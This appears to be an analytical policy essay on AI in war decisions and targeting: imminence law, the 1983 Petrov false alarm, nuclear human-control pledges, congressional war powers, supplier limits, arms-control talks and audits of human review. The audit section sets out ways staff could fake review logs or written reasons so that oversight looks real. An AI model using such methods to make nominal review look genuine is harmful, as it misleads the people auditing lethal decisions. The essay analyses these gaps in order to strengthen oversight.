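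O'Meara points out that Webster was describing the need to respond, not the timing of the attack, though many people read his words as a definition of an imminent attack. A response might then be necessary even if the attack is some way off, as long as the state has reached its last chance to defend itself effectively. Britain, the United States and Australia have adopted a list of factors that includes how soon and how likely the attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

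Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He would sometimes allow force against an enemy that is building weapons that will soon make it too dangerous to attack, provided that alternatives are impracticable and competent intelligence shows that force is needed now. O'Meara would require the state to identify a particular future attack. The disagreement matters for AI because the claim that the last chance to act is about to pass is a prediction, and governments increasingly get predictions from software.

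### Whether faster warning makes force lawful sooner

If the law turns on the last chance to act, a simple sum describes it:

*last moment to act = expected time of attack − time needed to respond*

Suppose an enemy plans to attack at noon, and the defending state needs six hours to decide and get its forces into position. It must start by 6 a.m. If software cuts the six hours to two, the state can wait until 10 a.m., which gives it four more hours to confirm the warning or talk to the enemy. A faster response should therefore mean that force becomes lawful later.

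But the enemy may react to the new system. If it fears a sudden first strike and moves its own attack up to 7 a.m., the last moment to act becomes 5 a.m., an hour earlier than it was before either side sped up.

Software can also make force look lawful sooner by changing what leaders believe. Suppose it forecasts a 90 percent chance of attack in three weeks and predicts that the enemy will hide its missiles by tomorrow. A government could cite several of the accepted factors and argue that it must strike tonight. The government would still have to show that diplomacy couldn't work, and the forecast might not cover that.

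Grimal and Pollard argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that AI could lawfully authorise self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call "highly provocative". One of their reasons is that AI would change how states judge necessity and last resort. A tested forecast would be better evidence than a minister's hunch. But even if a state knew the enemy's current intentions perfectly, the enemy could still decide not to attack, and a first strike would remove that possibility.

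A government can also create its own shortage of time. If the designers of a warning system give the president five minutes to respond, there may literally be no moment for deliberation, but the enemy did not set that limit. Webster's test makes sense as a limit on force only if the threat causes the urgency. A state could reply, as with self-imposed haste in individual attacks, that its own system is part of the circumstances, but that reply is weak if the state could have allowed more time.

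Governments can stretch the meaning of imminence without AI. On 10 March 2026, ten days after attacking Iran, the United States wrote to the Security Council that the imminence of the threat had to be judged in light of decades of Iranian conduct. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author helped draft earlier letters of this kind, replies that old attacks do not create a permanent right of self-defence. Before the attack, Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week, and its timing reportedly depended on an opportunity to strike Iran's Supreme Leader. If so, that opportunity set the deadline, rather than an imminent Iranian attack.

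### From a sensor alert to a leader's decision

Watson imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific. An AI system detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait, combines satellite images, radar and electronic signals, and raises an alert that the fleet may be preparing to deploy missiles. Other algorithms move missile defences and generate options for striking first. Within minutes, political leaders have a brief with confidence scores and recommended responses, although nobody is certain who is responsible.

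The table follows that sequence. The last column is an inference about how a government could use extra time.

| Stage | How AI could save time | What a pause could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alert | Spot a change as soon as it appears | Whether a different type of sensor also detects it |
| Interpretation | Combine many sources into one picture | An innocent explanation, such as an exercise |
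| Attribution | Match signals to known units | Who gave the order, or whether anyone did |
| Defensive moves | Reposition missile defences automatically | How the other side is likely to read the move |
| Options | Draft and rank responses | Choices the software left out, such as a phone call |
| Decision | Summarise everything on one screen | What lawyers, allies or the other government say |

Automating defensive moves may be the most dangerous way to save time. If the other side has a similar warning system, that system may detect the missile defences moving and raise its own alert. Each government's leaders could then receive a brief about the other's preparations before either government has decided anything.

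AI can also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. If software assesses a launch in two minutes instead of ten, the leader has eight more minutes to decide, unless aides bring a recommended response eight minutes earlier and expect an immediate answer.

One good use of those minutes is to get a second, independent confirmation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an enemy is preparing an attack on one day in 1,000. A system that catches every real case and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other days will give one true alarm and about ten false ones. It is right on 99 percent of days, but about ten of its 11 alarms are wrong. If a second system performs equally well and makes unrelated mistakes, an alarm from both is right about ten times in 11. The benefit would be smaller if both systems learned from the same data,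 because they would probably share many of their mistakes.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

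Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he put the odds that the warning was real at about even. He also thought that other officers on the rota, whose training was more strictly military, might have passed the warning on as real.

The Petrov case shows that a warning system can be badly wrong even when it reports high confidence, and that a person who is free to doubt it can stop the error from spreading. It is less clear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to launch would have required confirmation from several systems, so others might have caught the mistake. Petrov is also famous because he was right, and if the missiles had been real, the same hesitation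 would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had.

His reasoning would not always have worked either. In November 1979 an American warning centre's computers displayed a massive Soviet attack after someone fed them data from a training exercise. An officer who dismissed only small attacks would have believed it. Staff discovered the error by checking directly with the radar and satellite operators. Such checks are a more dependable safeguard than one officer's sense of how a war would start.

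An AI system could learn to recognize sunlight on clouds and might have prevented the alarm. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, so engineers would have to rely on tests and simulations. They couldn't measure how the system would perform in a real attack.

### AI advice in the war room

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, January 2026) introduces 13 research articles on AI and the decision to go to war, published in a Cambridge journal. Erskine and Miller expect AI to enter these decisions in two ways. Automated defences could start a war by responding to an apparent attack, and decision-support systems could influence leaders who still make the final choice.

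Erskine and Miller group the risks under four headings. Machines may escalate a conflict because they don't respond to signals as people do. For example, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines an autonomous submarine that fails to recognize a warning shot. Leaders may defer to software and lose the habit of judging for themselves. A government may be unable to explain a war it started on the advice of an opaque system. Software may also change how ministries and armed forces work, and make them slower to learn from criticism.

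These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their forecast is speculative, even though they call it "imminent and inevitable". They also rely heavily on the claim that language models only imitate judgement. Their argument works without it, since leaders would probably defer even more to a system with an excellent record.

Erskine and Miller's doubts about keeping a "human in the loop" are more useful. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each build their own AI systems and give the president competing assessments. Erskine and Miller see this as a further complication, but it could also be a safeguard, because a disagreement between two independent systems is a good reason to wait. The greater danger may be a single agreed summary that hides the disagreement.

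In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) makes the most direct case for delay. He wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and ambition is dangerous. He considers whether a war is likely to succeed and whether a limited strike will escalate, two questions that seem well suited to AI.

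Renic argues that data can't settle what counts as success. In 2011, software could have correctly predicted that NATO would defeat the Libyan government, but that prediction would not have established whether Libya would hold together afterwards. He also worries about "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing is better, as when a goalkeeper dives for a penalty that is going down the middle. A screen full of ranked military options could strengthen that tendency. He therefore wants governments to keep some slack in the process so people have time to weigh political, legal and moral questions.

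This is a strong argument against treating a forecast as a decision, but weaker as evidence about AI. Renic's examples, including Vietnam and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, mostly show leaders misjudging wars without AI. More time does not guarantee a better decision either. The United States and Britain debated invading Iraq for months before March 2003 and still relied on false intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Extra time helps if somebody uses it to challenge the case for war and can change the outcome.

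Another contributor plays devil's advocate by looking for possible benefits. As Erskine and Miller summarise the argument, AI could help commanders who advise on going to war by narrowing the possible courses of action, improving their understanding of a situation, and reducing the effects of fatigue. The contributor does not recommend using such systems and leaves others to weigh the benefits against the risks.

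Help with fatigue looks the most promising. A device that shows an adviser she has been awake for 30 hours gives her a reason to rest or hand over her work, without recommending whether to go to war. A better picture of the situation could also help if it shows what is uncertain. Narrowing the options is riskier because it can produce the triage trap, in which a commander never sees what the software removed. If the software cuts 40 options to three and all three are strikes, the leader may spend the time saved choosing among them. A safer design would always include waiting and negotiating, and let the leader look through the rejected options.

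### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. A non-binding "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul, which 61 states supported in September 2024, also calls for human control. Erskine and Miller reported in January 2026 that there was an apparent international consensus on this point and very little interest anywhere in handing the decision to a machine. However, they list no pledge from Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

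The US–China statement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and neither country can easily inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. It is still useful because it gives officials in both governments a reason to refuse a proposal for automatic launch.

The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge in US planning guidance is broader and keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Petrov's job was to inform a launch decision that others would make. A government could therefore replace everyone in his position with software and still comply with the US–China statement, but arguably not with the US guidance.

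None of the pledges that Erskine and Miller describe sets a minimum time for the decision. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, so human control may mean one person with a few minutes and a summary written by software. A government could require a second approval for using nuclear weapons first and still allow the president to retaliate alone. For this rule to cover false alarms, the government would have to count a launch based only on a warning as first use. Critics could reasonably object that a country that waits for an explosion might lose some of the weapons it needs to retaliate.

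### Consent from legislatures and allies

When a state is choosing whether to start a war, a vote in the legislature takes days or weeks and forces the government to present its case to people who can reject it. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 lets the president act before Congress votes. According to Common Dreams, the president must notify Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress authorises the war, stop after 60 days, with 30 more to withdraw.

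The 2026 war on Iran shows how much this order matters. In March the Senate voted 53 to 47 against requiring authorisation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War*. It rejected another attempt by 50 to 47 on 30 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). The deadline fell on 1 May, when President Trump declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities. Later that month a motion to halt the war failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

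If the House had been voting on whether to authorize the war, the same tie would have meant that the authorization failed. A government therefore needs less legislative support if it acts first than if it has to ask permission. The March vote suggests that the Senate might have approved the war if asked beforehand, although some senators may vote differently once troops are fighting.

Both chambers voted in June to halt the Iran war, the Senate by 50 to 48, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. The sponsor called the resolution binding, but the administration maintained that hostilities had ended in early April (Defense One, 2026). In late July, the House backed another halt, but the Senate blocked a similar measure (Zengerle, 2026). These votes came too late to prevent the opening attack or the deaths at Minab.

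Allies can also withhold consent, and they may have their own intelligence to check a warning against. According to Just Security, Spain and, at first, Britain limited military cooperation over Iran because they considered the war illegal. This didn't stop the attack, but it would have been a stronger check if the plan had depended on their bases. The need for consent can also harm a country that is really under attack, if an ally it relies on takes a week to agree.

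The best objection to delaying war until a legislature consents is that legislators can't debate while missiles are in the air, and a public debate about striking first would warn the enemy. Closed sessions help with secrecy, but they are still too slow when a government has only minutes to respond.

The law could let a president intercept missiles and repel an attack in progress without a vote, but require one before a planned campaign. The decision is harder when a government has a few days and claims that its last chance to act is about to pass. A small group of legislators from both parties could then review the evidence in secret within hours, with the power to refuse authorization. They might be wrong, and an enemy could gain from the delay. On the public evidence, the war with Iran was not such a case, because American planners had spent weeks adding targets and chose the day it began.

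## Who can require a pause, and what it does for legitimacy

A government that has won consent for a war still needs allies, voters and people near the fighting to accept individual attacks. An attack is legitimate if the people whose support the attacker needs accept that it was right, and they can reject an attack even if it was legal.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. In his example, a senior enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths is in a compound in a crowded area, and a strike would be lawful. Even a lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a peace settlement will need, split a coalition, or end local people's help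 to intelligence staff.

The legal adviser can do much of the work from the target file. The policy adviser needs to know who is negotiating with whom this week, which isn't in the file and may take a phone call. An adviser who thinks a strike is lawful but unwise has no legal rule to cite, so the attack will pause only if the force's own procedure allows it.

### Whether careful oversight is an advantage

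Summers doubts that Western forces can keep their present form of oversight while using AI at full speed. He wants allied governments to redesign that oversight and, before they finish integrating the software, to agree which judgements humans must still make. He argues that this would not weaken them, because good oversight is ultimately "a source of strategic advantage".

Coalitions offer some support for this claim. Spain and Britain limited military cooperation over Iran, which shows that an attacker can lose practical help when its partners object. But both governments objected to the decision to go to war, not to how American staffs checked targets. Oversight could also save allies time, because an officer who can see how a partner checked a target has less reason to repeat the work.

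The war in Gaza is harder to reconcile with this argument. Israel sharply loosened its limits on civilian harm in October 2023, and the United States kept arming Israel, although it withheld a shipment of large bombs in May 2024. The benefits of oversight are also harder to notice than its drawbacks, since a commander may never learn which ally or informant stayed loyal because of the reviews.

Summers's claim is plausible but unproven until someone compares units with similar missions but different review rules. A fair comparison would count tips from local people, permissions from partners, later enemy attacks and each unit's own losses. If the units with stricter rules got no more cooperation and lost more soldiers, that would be good evidence against his claim.

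The legal duty to take precautions doesn't depend on the answer. Summers's argument matters most for pauses the law doesn't require, such as one prompted by a policy adviser's objection to a lawful strike, because a force has to decide for itself whether to adopt them.

### Commanders and their rules of engagement

Commanders can quickly add or remove a pause by changing the rules of engagement. Israel's military leaders did both in the autumn of 2023. The commanders who can require a pause are often also under the most pressure to strike.

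In a coalition, it may be unclear whose rules apply. In the 90-second case on The Cove, a partner's software recommended the target and a partner's analysts prepared it, so the Australian officer has to ask over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australian law still binds the officer, but according to The Cove, Australian commanders in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. A rule written before deployment could settle the question, for instance by requiring Australians to check every recommendation from a partner.

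### Defence ministries

Defence ministries mostly set standards in general terms. US Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain's policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". One advantage of "appropriate" is that the same standard can apply to an incoming missile and to an office building. But it specifies no amount of time, so a reviewer given 20 seconds can't use it to show that 20 seconds is too little. The Arms Control Association also points out that the American phrase has lacked a clear definition.

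Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires that AI be used lawfully, in line with a set of values and with proportionate controls. According to The Cove, the policy does not yet define the standard a commander must meet when approving an AI recommendation. In September 2025, 42 states called for the stronger-sounding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but Australia did not join them.

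American policy is changing. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says his memorandum "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That reading is uncertain, because the directive containing the requirement dates from January 2023 and President Trump did not order the Pentagon to rewrite it until 5 June 2026. The Arms Control Association concluded more cautiously that Hegseth's order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

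The 2023 directive covers weapons, not software that advises people, so a staff could follow it exactly and still approve a thousand of Maven's recommendations in a day.

A ministry can also require a pause before software reaches a targeting cell. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* recommends that states also review decision-making software if it affects how forces use their weapons. The Cove suggests considering a new review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model.

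Repeated reviews would conflict with Hegseth's aim of fielding new models within 30 days, but the delay might do little harm. If a review takes six weeks, staff can use the previous version in the meantime. A force could make an exception for an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

### Congress

US federal law does not clearly prohibit an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control, as Carson and colleagues told Congress in June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the military AI bills that several senators introduced in May and June.

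Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring a pause, because it would require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. This would help with a blurred image of a lorry, but less with a case like Minab, where the software might not flag an out-of-date entry. Adam Schiff's bill would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Elissa Slotkin's would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, though the defense secretary could waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than trained people.

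Critics disagree about whether such a ban would work. González told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" was a loophole that could make the law meaningless. Klare told the magazine that the conditions for exceptions were very strict, but conceded that the Pentagon would find a way around Congress if it was determined to. Both may be right, since strict conditions for exceptions do little if officials can decide that the ban doesn't apply.

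The annual defence bill is more likely to become law than any of these bills alone. The Senate's summer version drew on several of them but dropped Slotkin's waiver. It would require commanders and operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and understand the context in which they use it. Staff would have to learn how to question and override its outputs, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The House version was less detailed but broader in one respect. It would require the Pentagon to extend its directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, wording that fits decision-support software well.

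According to Just Security, the legislation does not address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations or resolve how much time an operator needs. Unlike the proposed five-second minimum, a right to intervene does not guarantee time to use it. An officer who must check 200 recommendations by noon may have the authority to stop all of them but too little time to find a reason to. The bills also focus on the final decision, although software may already have chosen which buildings people looked at.

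The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Its announcement does not mention AI, and a negotiated bill still needs to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. The summer versions therefore show what each side wanted but may differ from the final law.

Congress can also use publicity. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House, heard from five witnesses, including Mysyshyn, who has criticized approval buttons, and staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), expressly includes decision-support systems. A hearing can embarrass officials and put questions on the record, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

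### Suppliers

Companies can refuse to sell software for some uses, or design it to require certain steps. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI soon agreed to the "any lawful use" terms. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request for an emergency stay. According to MeriTalk, two court cases were still pending when senators introduced their bills.

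The dispute had little to do with the speed of approvals. Claude was already part of Maven, where people formally chose the targets, and Anthropic's limits did not forbid this use. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of them, a reviewer could still have approved targets in seconds. Just Security adds that the dispute drew attention to the dangers of autonomous weapons, while tools for protecting civilians remained underfunded.

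A supplier could affect reviews more directly by designing the screen so that nobody can approve a target before opening its newest image. But the customer can ask for the step to be removed or buy from someone else, so one company's refusal slows a force only until another company agrees. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court filing that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven's workflows during the Iran war.

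People can also reasonably object to giving companies this role at all, because voters can't remove a company's executives, and a supplier that could block lawful defensive operations would have a great deal of unaccountable power. A company can still decline to sell a product it thinks is unreliable. The government can learn something about the product from that refusal, but it is a poor substitute for a law.

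### International talks

States have discussed military AI in two separate sets of talks. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 on AI in the military domain, which includes decision support. The exchanges let states and campaigners set priorities but created no new duty to slow an attack. In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch complained that abstract language about "responsibility" in earlier declarations on military AI could obscure states' existing duties.

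The other talks, on autonomous weapons, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By September 2026 an expert group had a draft text. In a statement to the group, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's combination of bans, regulations and a role for humans.

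On 21 November, the treaty's members agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. All 128 members have to agree, so a single government can block a text. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating elsewhere, which would probably be faster. But the countries that have the technology are the reluctant ones, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and they could stay out.

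The United States and Russia have argued in earlier rounds that existing humanitarian law is enough. They are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every attack, whatever technology the attacker uses. But those rules don't specify how much time a person needs to check a machine's recommendation, and lawyers still dispute whether an attacker may cite its own haste as a justification. States could answer these questions in a new agreement without replacing the existing rules.

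Some governments also argue that AI can protect civilians. Article 36, a British campaign group, replies in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm already visible in real wars. Calling the benefits imagined is a little unfair, since Maven reportedly spotted a farmer before US forces struck a field. But one such case doesn't show that the software has saved more civilians than it has endangered, and the governments that could publish better evidence have not done so.

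These texts differ in what they cover:

| Text | Decision support | Time, speed or scale |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not covered | Limits how long a weapon may operate, but not how fast people approve targets |
| Australian AI policy (2026) | Covered by general principles | No standard yet for approving an AI recommendation |
| Senate defence bill, summer version | Partly covered, mainly at the final decision | No limit on pace or number of targets |
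| House defence bill, summer version | Pentagon told to write rules for it | No limit on pace or number of targets |
| November 2026 agreement | Not covered | Two years to develop the rules themselves |
| ICRC proposals for autonomous weapons | Addressed separately | Limits on duration, area and number of engagements |
| Human Rights Watch conditions | Covered | Speed and scale within users' mental capacity |

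Many of the people involved see decision support as the acceptable use of AI. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Schogol that "the critical distinction" is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A negotiator could reasonably start with autonomous weapons on that basis, but most of the known cases of hurried approval involve decision-support software. The ICRC's proposed limit on the number of engagements would prevent one autonomous weapon from attacking 50 vehicles but would not apply to an officer who approves 50 strikes from a list.

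### The proposed moratorium

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States would have to keep speed and scale within what users can handle, and stop using unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. Decisions about life and death would have to be informed and deliberate, not automated in practice. The systems would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and governments would have to disclose how they use them.

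Much depends on what "basis" means. If software marks a building and an analyst independently confirms that it is a headquarters, the software may only have prompted the decision, but if the analyst just glances at the label and agrees, the software was the basis for it. Article 36's version is slightly clearer, because it would halt AI systems that generate or recommend targets. Neither wording seems to prevent a force from using software to look for reasons *not* to strike, such as a playground in a new image. A good moratorium would explicitly protect that use.

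The moratorium would immediately remove a large source of new targets, while a cap or a longer review could take months to design. It would also put the burden of proof on the armed forces, which have the data. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are deploying these systems before anyone has reliably tested them, and that the testing now happens on the battlefield.

But a pause would hurt some countries more than others. A country defending itself against a larger invader would lose a tool that its enemy might keep, and inspectors could hardly check what software runs inside an enemy headquarters. The explainability condition could also turn the pause into a permanent ban, since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches each output. States could reduce this problem by requiring measured error rates and access to the underlying evidence instead of a complete explanation.

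A moratorium wouldn't repair old files either, so the school at Minab would still have been on the target list.

### Telling a real pause from a nominal one

Whoever requires a pause needs a way to find out whether it happens. An outsider can start by working out how much time public claims about targeting speed leave for each decision. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* calculates that the US military's goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour would leave less than four seconds per decision, but this assumes that one person makes all the decisions, one after another.

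The court filing about Grok also cites "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", an average of one target every 173 seconds. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts could give each target 29 minutes of review, while 200 could give it almost five hours. The public can therefore learn little about the quality of review from the number of strikes unless the government also discloses how many people reviewed them, and when.

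**Logged review times** would provide part of the answer. Software can record when a reviewer opened and approved a file. Reviewers can cheat by leaving the file open while they do something else, so the log should also record which images and reports they opened. An auditor can then check the log against the staff rota, though a consistent log doesn't prove that reviewers thought about what they opened. If 400 files each show 40 minutes of review, the total is about 267 hours. Twenty people each working a 12-hour shift have only 240 hours, so some of the logged minutes must be false or count the same person's time twice.

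**Rejection rates** are harder to interpret, because a low rate may only mean that the files are good. How the rate changes with workload is more informative. Suppose reviewers reject 6 percent of files when they have six per shift, and 1 percent when they have 40. If the files come from the same source and a computer assigns them at random, the most likely explanation is that busy reviewers miss more problems. A staff could disguise this by sending the easy files to the busy shifts, or by nominating a few clearly unsuitable targets for reviewers to reject. The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch is harder to fake, as long as reviewers can't tell which errors were planted.

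Written reasons let an auditor check what the reviewer knew. "Image of 14 February shows guards at the gate and no children" gives the auditor a date and two facts to verify, while "target confirmed" gives them nothing to verify. An auditor can find explanations copied from old files by searching for repeated text, but not if staff use a language model to write a different, specific-sounding reason for every file. The record should therefore identify who wrote each part, link every fact to its source, and carry a time stamp from before the strike. Even then, a reviewer may sign a good draft without reading it.

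**Audits after strikes** test whether the pause caught mistakes. The Cove proposes a review record for strikes based on AI recommendations, including the model, its confidence, the evidence that people checked and any doubts about its training data. A force can make its audit results look better by choosing which strikes are audited, counting doubtful victims as fighters, or never finishing the difficult cases. Auditing a random sample of strikes prevents the first.

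The sample doesn't have to be large. If 2 percent of strikes hit the wrong target, the chance that a random sample of *n* strikes contains no mistakes is about

*0.98ⁿ*

An audit of 150 strikes would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistaken strike. If each strike took 20 hours to audit, ten people could finish in about seven and a half weeks. The audit would still fail if it relied on the old intelligence that caused the mistake, so auditors need new images and, where possible, accounts from people who were there.

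The US bills would produce only some of these records. Just Security notes that most of them focus on technical failures and incidents, and few specifically require reports on civilian harm or on people relying too much on software. They also give little guidance on what staff must keep so that someone can reconstruct a decision later. A program crash would probably go into the incident database, but an officer's approval of a false match after eight seconds might not, because the software and the officer both did what the procedure allowed.

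Secrecy limits all four measures. A government has good reasons to hide a live target file, which could reveal a source or warn the people targeted, and to hide the exact length of a pause, which an enemy could use to time its movements. These reasons weaken after the strike, and they hardly apply to totals. A government could publish monthly totals of targets, reviewers, rejections and overrides after a six-month delay without identifying any target, though outsiders would still have to trust the figures.

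Inspectors with security clearance could compare the totals with the files, and congressional committees could question the inspectors in private. Allies could make the same access a condition of sharing their bases or intelligence. The families of the dead have the least access. Groups such as Airwars can count victims and compare satellite images, which is often enough to establish what a missile hit, but they need the attacker's records to find out whether anyone looked at the building first.
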